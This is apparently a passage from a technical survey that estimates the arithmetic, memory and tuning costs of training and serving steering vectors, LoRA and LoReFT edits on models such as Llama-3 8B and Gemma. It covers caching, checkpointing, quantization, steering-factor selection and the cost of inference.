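Computing $\nabla_x$, which the backward pass carries to the layer below, takes another two operations per weight. Computing $\nabla_W$ also takes two per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition to the running total over tokens. Full fine-tuning needs the forward pass and both gradients, or about $6N$ operations per token.

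Freezing the weights removes only $\nabla_W$, so about $4N$ operations per token remain. This saves a third of the arithmetic, and training even fewer parameters can't save much more. In the Llama-3 8B experiments in *ReFT*, the number of trained parameters was 0.700% of the model's total for LoRA and 0.026% for LoReFT. Each trained parameter takes six operations per token, so LoRA's matrices add 0.042$N$ and LoReFT's add at most 0.0016$N$. The totals are 4.04$N$ and 4.00$N$, so LoReFT needs only 1% less arithmetic than LoRA even though it trains 27 times fewer parameters.

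Where the edit sits matters more than its size, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest trained parameter. In a model with $M$ layers whose lowest edit comes after layer $l$, the cost per token is

$$2N + 2N\left(1 - \frac{l}{M}\right) = N\left(4 - \frac{2l}{M}\right).$$

The compute is $3N$ for a vector added after layer 16 of 32. Cao and colleagues trained their Llama-2 vectors at layer 15, which requires 3.06$N$, and Wu and colleagues used layer 24 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B, which requires 3.2$N$. LoReFT's best setting for following instructions edits layers 3, 9, 18 and 24 of 32, and it requires 3.8$N$ because of the layer 3 edit alone. Removing that edit would reduce the compute to 3.4$N$, while removing the other three would save almost nothing.

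LoRA on the upper half of the layers also takes $3N$, so this saving doesn't depend on editing hidden states. The saving is limited because edits close to the output tend to work badly. Cao and colleagues found that vectors from every layer they compared had some effect, but layer 15 gave the strongest steering.

| Method, in a model with 32 layers | Forward | Gradients for hidden states | Gradients for weights | Total per token |
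|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $2N$ | $2N$ | $2N$ | $6N$ |
| LoRA, all layers | $2N$ | $2N$ | tiny | $4N$ |
| LoReFT, all layers | $2N$ | $2N$ | tiny | $4N$ |
| Steering vector after layer 16 | $2N$ | $N$ | tiny | $3N$ |
| Contrastive mean after layer 16 | $N$ | none | none | $N$, once |

The contrastive mean takes little compute mainly because it needs each example only once, whereas gradient descent usually goes through the data several times. *ReFT* used 6 epochs for commonsense reasoning and 12 for arithmetic. Six epochs at $4N$ come to $24N$ for each token in the training set, more than the $18N$ for three epochs of full fine-tuning at $6N$. Freezing the weights therefore saves no compute if the method needs twice as many epochs as full fine-tuning.

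### What the count leaves out

The largest omission is the part of attention that compares each token with the earlier ones. It uses no weights, and it grows with the length of the text. At 512 tokens, the limit in *ReFT*'s reasoning experiments, it adds about 1% to the arithmetic of a forward pass through LLaMA-7B. In a model of the same shape reading 32,000 tokens, it would add about 65%. Freezing the weights doesn't reduce this part, since its backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as its forward pass under every method. At that length, freezing would therefore cut the total arithmetic by about a fifth instead of a third.

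The output matrix comes after every possible edit, so the forward and backward passes always include it. In models with a large vocabulary, this raises the compute for an edit at mid-depth slightly above $3N$.

Training time also depends on more than the number of operations. A GPU is much less efficient on short operations than on large matrix products, and a LoReFT edit consists of several short operations per layer, including those that keep the rows of $R$ orthonormal. By the count above, the edits account for at most 0.04% of the arithmetic in the Llama-3 8B run, but they can take a larger share of the time. We therefore can't tell from the count whether LoReFT runs slightly faster or slower than LoRA.

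### Caching the layers below the edit

Training doesn't change the hidden states below the lowest edit, so a program can compute them in the first epoch, save them, and start every later pass at the edited layer. In the loss used by Cao and colleagues, for example, the lower layers turn the question into hidden states $A_L(q)$, and the upper layers compute the response probabilities from $A_L(q) + v$, so only the upper layers' computation depends on the steering vector $v$.

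With the lower states saved, each pass costs

$$4N\left(1 - \frac{l}{M}\right),$$

or $2N$ at mid-depth. Eighteen epochs then take $N + 18 \times 2N = 37N$ for each token in the training set, against $54N$ without caching, a saving of 31%.

Saving hidden states for reuse requires storage. At 16 bits per number, a hidden state of width 4,096 takes 8 kilobytes per token. A set of 72 preference pairs, with 150 tokens for each prompt and response combined, takes 177 megabytes, which fits easily in memory. The 170,000 commonsense examples in *ReFT* would need about 139 gigabytes if they averaged 100 tokens. Reading the states from a fast drive is still quicker than recomputing them, but the training program has to be written to do so.

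Caching fails in a few common cases:

- LoReFT and LoRA on every layer leave almost nothing below the lowest edit. The best LoReFT setting for reasoning is of this kind.
- Some older models, such as BERT, apply dropout inside their layers during training. This sets random values to zero, so the lower states differ from one epoch to the next unless one turns it off.
- If training sees each example only once, there is no second pass to save on.
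- In reward training, the model writes new responses at every step, so there are no old hidden states for them. The program could, however, keep the lower states it computed while generating a response and reuse them in the training pass that follows.

### Four edited tokens and a nearly full backward pass

A LoReFT intervention may edit only four tokens of the prompt, but the backward pass has to cover more than those four.

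For example, an edit might be trained on a 50-token prompt and a 200-token response, and applied to the last four prompt tokens after layer 16 of 32. The loss measures how well the model predicts the response, and the response tokens pick up the effect of the edit by attending to the edited tokens in layers 17 to 32. Computing the gradient of the loss with respect to an edited token's key or value at layer 20 requires the gradients of the response tokens' hidden states after layer 20. Those depend on the same tokens' gradients after layer 21, and so on up to the output. The backward pass therefore goes through all 16 upper layers for every response token.

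The forward pass takes $250 \times 2N = 500N$ operations. The backward pass covers the 200 response tokens and the four edited ones, at $N$ each, which brings the total to $704N$. Editing all 250 tokens would bring it to $750N$. Restricting the edit to four tokens therefore saves 6%, but only if the program handles token positions separately, and the usual program processes the whole text as a block.

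If the intervention also edits the start of the prompt, as *ReFT* usually does, the 6% disappears too. All later prompt tokens attend to the first one, and the response tokens attend to them, so the edit affects the loss through every position.

Editing only the end of the prompt has an advantage over LoRA, because the program could process the earlier tokens once and reuse the results. In a model that reads from left to right, the edit changes nothing before the first edited token at any layer, so the keys and values of those tokens can be saved. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 10, an edit to the last four prompt tokens would leave 14 tokens to process in each later epoch. LoRA can't reuse keys and values because each update changes them for every token. But the saved keys and values for layers 17 to 32 of Llama-3 8B would take up about 65 megabytes per example, so saving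 them is practical mainly for small datasets or for examples that share a long prompt.

### Passes per preference pair

The losses differ in how many passes through the model they require for each pair of responses. Cross-entropy uses only the target response, so it requires one forward pass with the intervention applied and one backward pass.

BiPO scores both responses in a preference pair with the steering vector active, which takes two forward and two backward passes. It also compares these scores with the unsteered model's, which takes two more forward passes but no backward passes.

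RePS scores both responses twice, once with the vector added and once with the component along it removed. This takes four intervened forward passes and four backward passes. Computing the weights $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ also takes the same two reference passes as BiPO.

Each reference score is a single number that never changes during training, so the 144 scores for 72 pairs can be computed at the start and saved. Preference training of a whole model often keeps a second copy of the model in memory to supply these scores. Cao and colleagues point out that BiPO needs only one model, since switching off the vector gives the reference model. This saves 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, though LoRA allows the same saving because it can also be switched off.

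For a vector at mid-depth, and two responses of equal length, the cost of one pair in units of $N$ operations per token of one response is:

| | Cross-entropy | BiPO | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Reference scores saved | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Lower hidden states saved as well | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The number of epochs can widen these gaps. For vectors on Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues selected 6 epochs for cross-entropy, 12 for BiPO and 18 for RePS after a hyperparameter search. If cross-entropy visits each of the 72 targets once per epoch, the totals are 432, 1,728 and 5,184 intervened passes. RePS thus took 12 times as many passes as cross-entropy for an AxBench score 0.09 higher at layer 10. The search also included 18 epochs for cross-entropy, but they selected 6, so longer training would probably not have closed the difference in score. RePS took 6 times as many passes as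 cross-entropy on Gemma-2-9B and only 2.7 times as many on Gemma-3-12B, where cross-entropy trained for more epochs than RePS.

Reward training also requires generating the responses. Generation takes only $2N$ operations per token, but it is slow because the model produces one token at a time and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each one. Reading 16 gigabytes takes about 8 milliseconds on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so 200 tokens take at least 1.6 seconds. Eight responses generated together can share these reads. The training pass over the same 1,600 tokens would take about 0.3 seconds if the GPU ran at 40% of its peak speed. Generation therefore takes most of the time, and using a smaller intervention doesn't shorten it.

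Losses on hidden states at a layer $m$ are at the other extreme, because neither the forward nor the backward pass has to go above that layer. If the edit is after layer 8 of 32, the target is at layer 16, and the hidden states from the lower layers are saved, a step takes about $N$ FLOPs per token. If the target is at the edited layer, no gradient passes through the model.

### Where the memory goes

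During training, a GPU's memory has to hold the weights, the gradients of the trained parameters, the optimizer's state, and the *activations*, which are the values from the forward pass that the backward pass will use.

A common set-up for mixed-precision training with Adam needs 16 bytes of memory per trained parameter. It stores a 16-bit copy of the parameter for the matrix products (2 bytes), a 16-bit gradient (2 bytes), a 32-bit copy precise enough to register small updates (4 bytes), and Adam's two running averages at 32 bits each (8 bytes in total). A frozen weight needs only the 16-bit copy.

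For Llama-3 8B, full fine-tuning at this rate takes 128 gigabytes, excluding activations. Frozen weights take 16 gigabytes, to which LoRA at 0.700% adds 0.9 gigabytes, LoReFT at 0.026% adds 0.03 gigabytes, and a single steering vector adds 66 kilobytes. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA saves 111 gigabytes, but switching from LoRA to LoReFT saves less than one more, because LoRA has already removed nearly all the memory that depends on the number of trained parameters.

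The program can discard the input to a frozen matrix, because the formula $\nabla_x = W^\top g$ contains the weights but not $x$, but it has to keep the inputs to nonlinear steps. In the gated feed-forward network, the gradient for each of the two inner vectors depends on the value of the other. For similar reasons, the program has to keep the queries, keys and values in attention, and the vector that each normalization step takes as input.

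For Llama-3 8B, with a width of 4,096 and an inner width of 14,336, a program that stores as little as possible without recomputing matrix products keeps these values for every token in every layer:

| Activation | Numbers stored | When the program needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before attention and before the feed-forward network | 8,192 | always |
| Queries, keys, values and the joined output of the heads | 10,240 | always |
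| The two inner vectors of the feed-forward network | 28,672 | always |
| Other inputs to the weight matrices | 22,528 | only when training those matrices |

This gives LoReFT a memory advantage over LoRA that can't be seen from its parameter count. The gradient for a LoRA matrix $A$ is $B^\top g\,x^\top$, where $x$ is the full input to the adapted matrix. LoRA on the attention and feed-forward matrices therefore has to store the values in the last row, as full fine-tuning does. A LoReFT edit needs only the hidden states at the positions it edits. LoRA stores 69,632 numbers per token and layer, while LoReFT stores 47,104 plus a negligible amount for the edits.

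At 2 bytes per number and 32 layers, that is 4.5 megabytes per token for LoRA and 3.0 for LoReFT. A vector at mid-depth needs 1.5, because the program can discard everything below the edit as soon as it has been used. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, such as eight texts of 512 tokens, the totals in gigabytes are:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoReFT, all layers | Vector after layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
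| Frozen weights | 0 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Trained parameters, gradients and optimizer | 128.5 | 0.9 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| Activations | 18.3 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| Total | 146.7 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.2 |

LoReFT needs 19% less memory than LoRA on these figures, and nearly all the difference comes from the activations. The figures are minimums, and real programs often store more. All four methods also need a score for every vocabulary entry at each position where they compute the loss. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so 32-bit scores for all 4,096 tokens take another 2.1 gigabytes, and their gradient can take the same amount again.

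The advantage also depends on the length of the texts. The weights take up the same memory whatever the batch size, while the memory for activations grows with the number of tokens. With a batch of only 512 tokens, LoRA would need 19.2 gigabytes and LoReFT 17.6, a difference of 8%.

### Checkpointing and quantization

*Checkpointing* stores only the hidden state between layers and recomputes everything else when the backward pass reaches each layer. For Llama-3 8B, this reduces the stored activations from 3.0 or 4.5 megabytes per token to 0.26, plus all the activations of the layer being recomputed. The recomputation is a second forward pass through the layers that the backward pass covers. It raises the arithmetic for full fine-tuning from $6N$ to $8N$, for a vector at mid-depth from $3N$ to $4N$, and for LoRA and LoReFT on all layers from $4N$ to $6N$, as much as full fine-tuning without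 checkpointing.

In the example above, checkpointing lowers the total to 18.6 gigabytes for LoRA, 17.6 for LoReFT and 17.0 for the vector. LoReFT's memory saving over LoRA shrinks from 19% to 5%, because each method now holds the extra activations for only one layer at a time. People short of memory would benefit most from this saving, but they are likely to use checkpointing, which reduces it.

*Quantization* stores the frozen weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the weights of Llama-3 8B take up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16, plus a little for scaling constants. This is easier with frozen weights, because 4-bit weights are too coarse to hold the small updates of ordinary training. The program converts each matrix back to 16 bits before using it, so the matrix multiplications take the same number of operations, and the conversion usually makes each step slightly slower. The activations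 take up as much memory as before.

Quantization saves the same 12 gigabytes for LoRA, LoReFT and a steering vector. With both techniques together, the example needs about 6.6 gigabytes for LoRA, 5.5 for LoReFT and 4.9 for the vector. LoRA's 0.9 gigabytes for trained parameters is then a noticeable share of the total, though the difference would rarely change which GPU someone has to buy. A vector trained on a quantized model is fitted to hidden states that differ slightly from the original's, so it is worth testing again before using it on the unquantized model.

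### Measured training times

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA shortened training on GPT-3 by a quarter, somewhat less than the third that the count predicts.

*ReFT* reports that training a 7B Llama-2 with LoReFT on 1,000 instruction examples took 18 minutes on one A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. The experiment limited texts to 768 tokens, so an epoch has at most 768,000 tokens. At 3.8$N$ operations per token, that is at most $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ operations. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it reached 40% of that, an epoch of full-length texts would take 2.6 minutes, and 18 minutes would be enough for about seven epochs. The estimate therefore has the right order of magnitude, but how closely it matches the reported time depends on the number of epochs and the actual length of the texts.

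At the same efficiency, LoRA on every layer would take about 19 minutes for the same job and full fine-tuning about 28. The 18-minute run was short mainly because it used only 1,000 examples. The full dataset is 64 times as large, so using 1,000 examples cuts the compute of any method by a factor of 64.

*ReFT* ran all its experiments on single GPUs. Full fine-tuning of the larger models would not have fitted on one in the usual set-up, since a 7B model needs about 108 gigabytes before counting activations. LoRA would have fitted, because its trained parameters, which amount to 0.826% of LLaMA-7B, need only 0.9 gigabytes.

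A direct test would train LoRA and LoReFT on the same machine with the same data and the same number of epochs. *ReFT*'s main comparisons don't provide this test, because *ReFT* takes LoRA's scores from earlier papers. *ReFT* calls for future benchmarks that allow "compute- or time-matched" tuning. Based on the counts above, the two methods' times should differ by at most a few percent, unless LoReFT's short operations slow it down.

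Wu and colleagues report 5 to 8 minutes of training per concept for RePS, on a mix of GPUs that included the A100. With 5,184 intervened passes and 2,592 reference passes of about 150 tokens each, the estimated time from the operation count is a little over one minute for Gemma-2-2B and about four minutes for Gemma-2-9B, on an A100 running at 40% of its peak. The measured range is close to the estimate for the larger model and well above it for the smaller one. Batches of six short pairs are probably too small to use a fast GPU fully, in which case the operation count gives only a lower limit on the time. The 5 to 8 minutes also cover only a single run, and searching for good settings multiplies that time.

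*FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest differences, from timing four steering methods on Llama 3-8B. BiPO took 8,951 seconds, or about two and a half hours, while the other three took between 70 and 156 seconds. The paper's own method took 113 seconds, so BiPO took 79 times as long.

The number of trained parameters can't explain this. A BiPO vector for this model has 4,096 parameters. Weng and colleagues' method uses a module to choose a different steering vector for each query. That module includes two trained matrices with 4,096 columns each, so it has at least twice as many parameters as BiPO's vector. Weng and colleagues nevertheless credit their method's speed to its "minimal parameter count".

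The loss better explains the difference in training time. The small module's loss compares the chosen vector with the difference between the hidden states of a preferred and an undesired response. Once the model's forward passes have produced these hidden states, the rest of training involves only the small module. BiPO must run both responses forward and backward through the model at every step. Its training time therefore grows with the number of epochs multiplied by the size of the model, whereas extra epochs of the small module add almost no time.

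The factor of 79 depends on how many epochs BiPO ran for, so it shouldn't be taken as a general ratio. If the original run saved neither the reference scores nor the lower hidden states, saving both could reduce the factor by more than half at mid-depth. According to a footnote, one memory figure is a total over four GPUs, so the methods may not all have used the same hardware.

The memory figures fit the breakdown above. Weng and colleagues' method used 16.2 gigabytes, barely more than the 16.1 that the frozen weights occupy at 16 bits, as expected when no gradient passes through the model. TruthFlow, which also learns a vector for each query from hidden states, used 17.7 gigabytes. AlphaSteer was the fastest of the four at 70 seconds but used 27.5 gigabytes. It keeps its steering vector fixed and learns a large matrix that determines when to apply the vector.

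## The cost of choosing strength, layer and learning rate

Training a vector takes a few minutes once a good layer, learning rate and number of epochs are known, but finding them takes dozens of further training runs. The finished vector may then need another search for its steering factor.

### Why a vector needs a steering factor

The effect of a steering vector depends on its length relative to the hidden state's length. Models such as Gemma and Llama rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward step, so those steps depend mostly on its direction. Suppose a hidden state has length 100 and the steering vector is at right angles to it. Adding a vector of length 5 turns the hidden state by 3 degrees, which may not change the output. Adding one of length 500 turns it by 79 degrees. After rescaling, the original hidden state's contribution is only a fifth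 of its former size, and the model tends to repeat the concept instead of answering the question.

The right length differs between models and layers, partly because hidden states tend to get longer as each layer adds its output. The vectors that Wu and colleagues trained had lengths of about 20 to 30. The researchers multiplied them by factors of 2 to 20 for Gemma-2 and 20 to 200 for Gemma-3, chosen to bring the result close to the typical length of a hidden state. The best factor also differs between vectors in the same layer.

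### Selecting the factor after training

The usual remedy is to try many factors on the finished vector and keep the one with the highest average score. For each factor, the steered model responds to a few instructions and a judging model scores the responses.

Bao and colleagues estimate that tuning takes hundreds of steered responses per vector. AxBench tests 14 factors on 10 instructions each, which makes 140 responses. Only half of those are used to choose the factor, so someone who doesn't need a benchmark score could use 70. The judge gives three ratings per response, which makes 420 per vector and 210,000 for 500 concepts.

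Wu and colleagues report that generating the responses for one concept takes up to 5 minutes when responses have at most 128 tokens, and 5 to 10 minutes at 768 tokens. Bao and colleagues trained a cross-entropy vector for Gemma-2-2B in about 1.5 minutes. The two groups used different GPUs, but selecting a factor can evidently take longer than training the vector, even though it needs only about a fifth of the arithmetic. This is because the model has to generate the responses one token at a time.

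The choice is also noisy. Each factor's average comes from five randomly sampled responses, so the chosen factor may have scored best partly by chance.

### Factors and learning rates during training

The original AxBench experiments trained vectors with the factor fixed at 1. These vectors scored 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B, even when the factor was selected after training.

The likely reason is that Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. One step therefore changes each coordinate of $v$ by about the learning rate $\eta$, however large the gradient is, and changes each coordinate of the edit $\alpha v$ by about $\alpha\eta$. For example, six epochs of 72 examples in batches of 12 make 36 steps. At a learning rate of 0.04, each coordinate of the edit can then move by at most about 1.4 if $\alpha = 1$ and about 14 if $\alpha = 10$.

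For a fixed factor, strength and learning rate are one setting. Training $v$ with a factor of 10 and a rate of 0.04 gives the same edits as training with a factor of 1 and a rate of 0.4, if both start from the same edit. With a factor of 1, training may end before the vector grows long enough.

Wu and colleagues instead draw the factor at random from a list of ten values at every training step. This makes the steps larger and trains the vector to work at a range of strengths. In their hyperparameter search, scores varied much less between settings with factor sampling than without it, so a poorly chosen setting lowered the score less.

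Even with sampling, a factor still has to be selected afterwards, and the list is another setting to choose. When Bao and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B, a list from 60 to 600 gave scores of about 0.41 with cross-entropy and 0.56 with RePS. With a list from 20 to 200, the scores were 0.80 and 0.95.

Wu and colleagues also tried having the model set its own factor for each token, either with a small trained layer or by selecting from a list. Both versions slowed training and generation and brought no significant gain.

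### Training the factor and the direction together

Bao and colleagues train the factor $\alpha$ along with the vector $v$. The edit $z = \alpha v$ then has $d + 1$ parameters for a model of width $d$, but it can produce only the same vectors as before. Any benefit must come from how training proceeds, so the initial values and learning rates matter a lot.

To choose them, Bao and colleagues ask what happens as the width grows. In a well-designed model the entries of the hidden state keep roughly the same size at any width. The entries of $z$ should do so too, or the edit would become negligible or overwhelming in wide models. One training step changes the edit by

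$$\Delta z = (\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v).$$

The three terms are the changes from updating only the factor, only the direction, and both. Bao and colleagues require the entries of all three to have constant size, so that training changes both the factor and the direction and neither dominates.

With Adam, $\Delta\alpha$ is about as large as the factor's learning rate $\eta_\alpha$, and each entry of $\Delta v$ is about as large as the direction's rate $\eta_v$. The conditions follow:

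- For $(\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$ to stay constant, $\eta_\alpha\eta_v$ must stay constant. If one rate grows with the width, the other has to shrink in proportion.
- For $(\Delta\alpha)\,v$ to stay constant as well, the entries of $v$ can't grow faster with width than $\eta_v$ does. This limits their initial size.
- For $\alpha\,(\Delta v)$, the same reasoning limits the initial factor to the order of $\eta_\alpha$.

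These conditions allow many solutions. The direction's rate could shrink as $1/d$ while the factor's grows as $d$, or both could stay fixed. Bao and colleagues settle the matter by convention. They start the direction with Kaiming initialization, a common scheme that draws random entries with a variance proportional to $1/d$, and they set each initial size to the largest order allowed. This gives

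$$v_0 \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\lambda}{d}\right), \qquad \alpha_0 = \beta\sqrt{d}, \qquad \eta_v \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \eta_\alpha \propto \sqrt d.$$

Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, whose square root is 48. With $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the factor starts at 96 and the direction's entries at about 0.02, so the edit's entries start at about 2. Training therefore starts from a sizeable random edit, unlike LoRA, which starts from the unchanged model. In a model four times as wide, the factor's initial value and learning rate would double, and the direction's initial entries and learning rate would halve.

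The same conditions hold for an edit that sets the component along $v$ instead of adding to it. Bao and colleagues found no essential difference between the two edits in practice and recommend addition because it is simpler.

### What remains for grid search

The scaling argument determines only how the settings should change with width. Their actual values depend on $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the constants in both learning rates. Bao and colleagues find these and the number of epochs by grid search.

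They first tried a range of values on ten concepts per model. The vectors were highly sensitive to these settings. Concept ratings were highest when $\beta$ was above 1 and the factor had a higher learning rate than the direction, which agrees with the general idea that the factor should start large and learn fast.

The experiments hardly test the square roots. The square root of the width rises by a factor of only 1.5 from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-32B, the widest model tested, and the final grid for the factor's learning rate was coarser than that, with values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 20. The selected rates don't follow the predicted pattern either. The product of the factor's and the direction's rates should stay roughly constant, but it ranged from 0.0004 to 0.8 across models, losses and choices of token positions. For one Qwen vector, the selected rate was 0.01 for the factor, lower than the 0.04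 for the direction.

Some of these rates are so low that the factor can barely have changed. For vectors that edit every token of Gemma-2-9B, the search selected $\beta = 2$ and a learning rate of 0.1 for the factor. The factor starts at about 120, and cross-entropy training takes 108 steps, so it can change by at most about 11. Nearly all the learning must have happened in $v$, whose length can still adapt to each concept. Joint training here is close to training with a large fixed factor. A run with the factor frozen at 120 would show whether training the factor contributes anything.

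### Effect on AxBench scores

The scores below are for vectors that edit every token. The jointly trained vectors use the factor that training produced, while the others use the best factor found for each concept after training. A dash means there is no score for that model.

| Loss | Factor | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | fixed at 1, then selected | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
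| | sampled, then selected | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| | trained jointly | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Preference | sampled, then selected | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| | trained jointly | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer fixing the factor at 1. Joint training adds 0.03 to 0.12 to the score with cross-entropy. It adds less with the preference loss, and on Gemma-2-9B the score falls from 0.892 to 0.886.

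A difference of 0.006 from a single random seed is too small to mean much. The two preference rows also used different losses. The sampled vectors were trained with the full RePS loss, and the jointly trained ones with only a positive branch, because Bao and colleagues weren't trying to suppress concepts. Joint training would be preferable even if the scores were equal, because it avoids a search for every vector.

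The cross-entropy gains are less clear-cut than they appear, because the jointly trained vectors were tuned more extensively. Their grid for Gemma-2 has four values of $\beta$, two of $\lambda$, four learning rates for the factor, two for the direction, and three numbers of epochs, which makes 192 combinations at a single layer. The grid for the sampled vectors has 24 combinations per layer. In the selected settings for Gemma-2-2B, joint training also ran for 12 epochs, compared with 6 for sampling.

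### Search budgets

Wu and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of two batch sizes, two learning rates, three numbers of epochs and two dropout rates. They tried each combination at three layers of Gemma-2, for 72 runs, and at seven layers of Gemma-3, for 168 runs. They ran the same search for each pairing of a loss with a type of intervention, so that no method would score higher merely because it was tuned more.

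The full search takes 168 runs because all 24 combinations of the other settings are tried at each of seven layers. The choice of layer still has to be tested, since Wu and colleagues found that scores differed drastically between layers of the Gemma-3 models. A smaller search would compare the seven layers at one reasonable setting and then try the 24 combinations at the best layer, for about 31 runs. This could miss a layer that does well only at an unusual learning rate.

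For Gemma-2, the benchmark reused the best settings from one layer at other layers, so its two layers shared one search.

A fixed budget can still leave a method poorly tuned. LoRA and LoReFT needed much lower learning rates on Gemma-3 than steering vectors did, so Wu and colleagues gave them a separate grid. They gave up tuning LoReFT on Gemma-3-27B because reasonable performance would have required "an impractically large number" of runs. They still report scores of 0.129 and 0.436 for it, but no selected settings. Those scores probably reflect how hard LoReFT is to tune on this model more than what it can achieve.

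### When search costs more than training

Each run in the search has to cover several concepts, because settings that suit one may not suit another. Wu and colleagues used three. If $R$ is the number of runs, $k$ the number of development concepts, $T$ the time to train one vector and $E$ the time to select its factor, then the cost of each of $S$ finished vectors is

$$T + E + \frac{Rk\,(T+E)}{S}.$$

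The last term is each vector's share of the search. It exceeds the rest when the search trains more vectors than the project will use ($S < Rk$).

For Gemma-2, the search uses 72 runs on each of three concepts, so it trains 216 vectors. The benchmark then uses 500 concepts at each of two layers, so the search adds about 22% to the compute for each finished vector. For Gemma-3, the search uses 168 runs and trains 504 vectors to find settings for 100 concepts, which takes about five times as much compute as producing the final vectors. At 5 to 8 minutes each, training the 504 vectors takes 42 to 67 hours on one GPU, and scoring them could take just as long.

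Joint training shifts computation from tuning each vector to a shared search. Bao and colleagues estimate that this saves computation overall after about 55 vectors. They divide the search's extra runs, at most 768, by the 14 factors they would otherwise have to try for each vector.

That calculation treats a training run as if it cost the same as trying one factor. On the timings above, trying a factor takes about 20 seconds, while training a vector takes 1.5 minutes with cross-entropy and up to 8 with the preference loss. Each run also covers three concepts. We can redo the estimate with the actual grids for one layer, 192 runs for joint training and 24 for sampling, and with 5 minutes saved for every vector that needs no selection:

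- With cross-entropy at 1.5 minutes per vector, the joint search takes about 18 hours and the other about 8. Joint training breaks even after roughly 120 vectors.
- With the preference loss at 8 minutes per vector, the searches take about 80 and 16 hours, and the break-even point is near 780 vectors.

These figures are rough because they combine timings from different machines, and a smaller grid would lower both. Still, joint training saves time mainly for people who want hundreds of vectors at the same layer. For a dozen, it would be quicker to sample factors during training and select one for each vector afterwards.

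A project that needs only one vector can't spread the work of the search over several, and a judging model may not be able to determine the right strength. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a vector that makes Llama-3.1-70B more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. To vary the strength like the dose of a drug, they used five factors from −1 to 1. Before the main trials, 297 people checked the steered responses. Relationship-seeking rose steadily with the factor, and coherence showed no significant trend.

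In the main trials, however, people found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a factor of 0.5. Someone choosing the factor by how strongly the trait appears would have picked full strength, a factor of 1, instead of the 0.5 that people liked best. Joint training wouldn't have helped, because it produces a single strength that suits the training responses.

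## The cost of using a trained intervention

Using a trained intervention can add computation to every request and make the model worse at unrelated tasks. The added computation is usually tiny, but the loss of ability can be severe. With one kind of steering vector active, Gemma-2-9B solved fewer than 10% of the problems in an arithmetic set on which it normally gets 93% right.

### Merged and separate LoRA

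A LoRA merged into the weights adds no computation at inference, but *CaraServe* (2024) points out that a model can merge with only one LoRA at a time. Serving ten tasks with merged LoRAs therefore takes ten copies of the model. Each copy of Llama-2 7B takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

The alternative is to keep the matrices separate and compute $W_0x + BAx$ on every pass. A server can then batch requests for different LoRAs and multiply them all by $W_0$ together. It still has to compute $BAx$ separately for each LoRA, because these products don't fit into the shared matrix multiplication (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). *S-LoRA* (2023) uses special GPU code for this step and reports that the savings from sharing $W_0$ far exceed the extra work. With a similar system, *LoRA Land* (2024) served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from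 one A100.

A rank-8 LoRA on all seven weight matrices in each layer of Llama-2 7B has 20 million parameters and adds only about 0.3% to the operations per token. Memory is the tighter limit. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-64 LoRA for Llama-3 8B takes 0.21 gigabytes, so 100 gigabytes hold 474 of them. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward networks in each layer, and a LoRA needs separate matrices for each one. A LoRA for Qwen3 30B-A3B therefore takes 6.18 gigabytes, and only 16 fit in the same space.

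A request whose LoRA isn't in GPU memory has to wait until there is room to load it. Chen and colleagues tested this with 256 LoRAs for Mixtral 8x7B. When the GPUs could hold only a small fraction of them, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for their first token, compared with a target of a quarter of a second.

Edits to the residual stream should avoid most of this problem. All the experts in a layer write to the same stream, so the size of an edit depends on the model's width and depth, not on the number of experts. A rank-8 LoReFT edit in every layer of Llama-3 8B takes 4.2 megabytes, and a steering vector takes 8 kilobytes. Part of the gap between LoRA and LoReFT is due to rank, since a rank-8 LoRA would be an eighth of the size that Chen and colleagues give. Vectors are also easy to batch, because the server can stack one per request into a matrix and add them all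 at once.

### Arithmetic and storage for each method

A system prompt, an instruction that the operator puts before the user's message, can also change a model's behaviour, and it needs no training. However, it adds tokens that the model has to process once. The model then has to keep their keys and values in memory, because every later token attends to them. This store, the *KV cache*, takes about half a megabyte per token in Llama-2 7B.

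The table compares the options for Llama-2 7B with a context of 4,096 tokens. The LoReFT edit applies to the first seven and last seven tokens of the prompt in every layer.

| Method | Storage per behaviour | Extra arithmetic on the prompt | Extra arithmetic per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, merged | 13.5 GB, a whole model | none | none |
| LoRA, rank 8, separate | 40 MB | 0.3% | 0.3% |
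| Steering vector at every token | 8 KB | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
| LoReFT, rank 8, prompt tokens only | 4.2 MB | less than 0.5% of one token's | none |
| System prompt of 100 tokens | 52 MB of KV cache | 100 more tokens | 0.3% |

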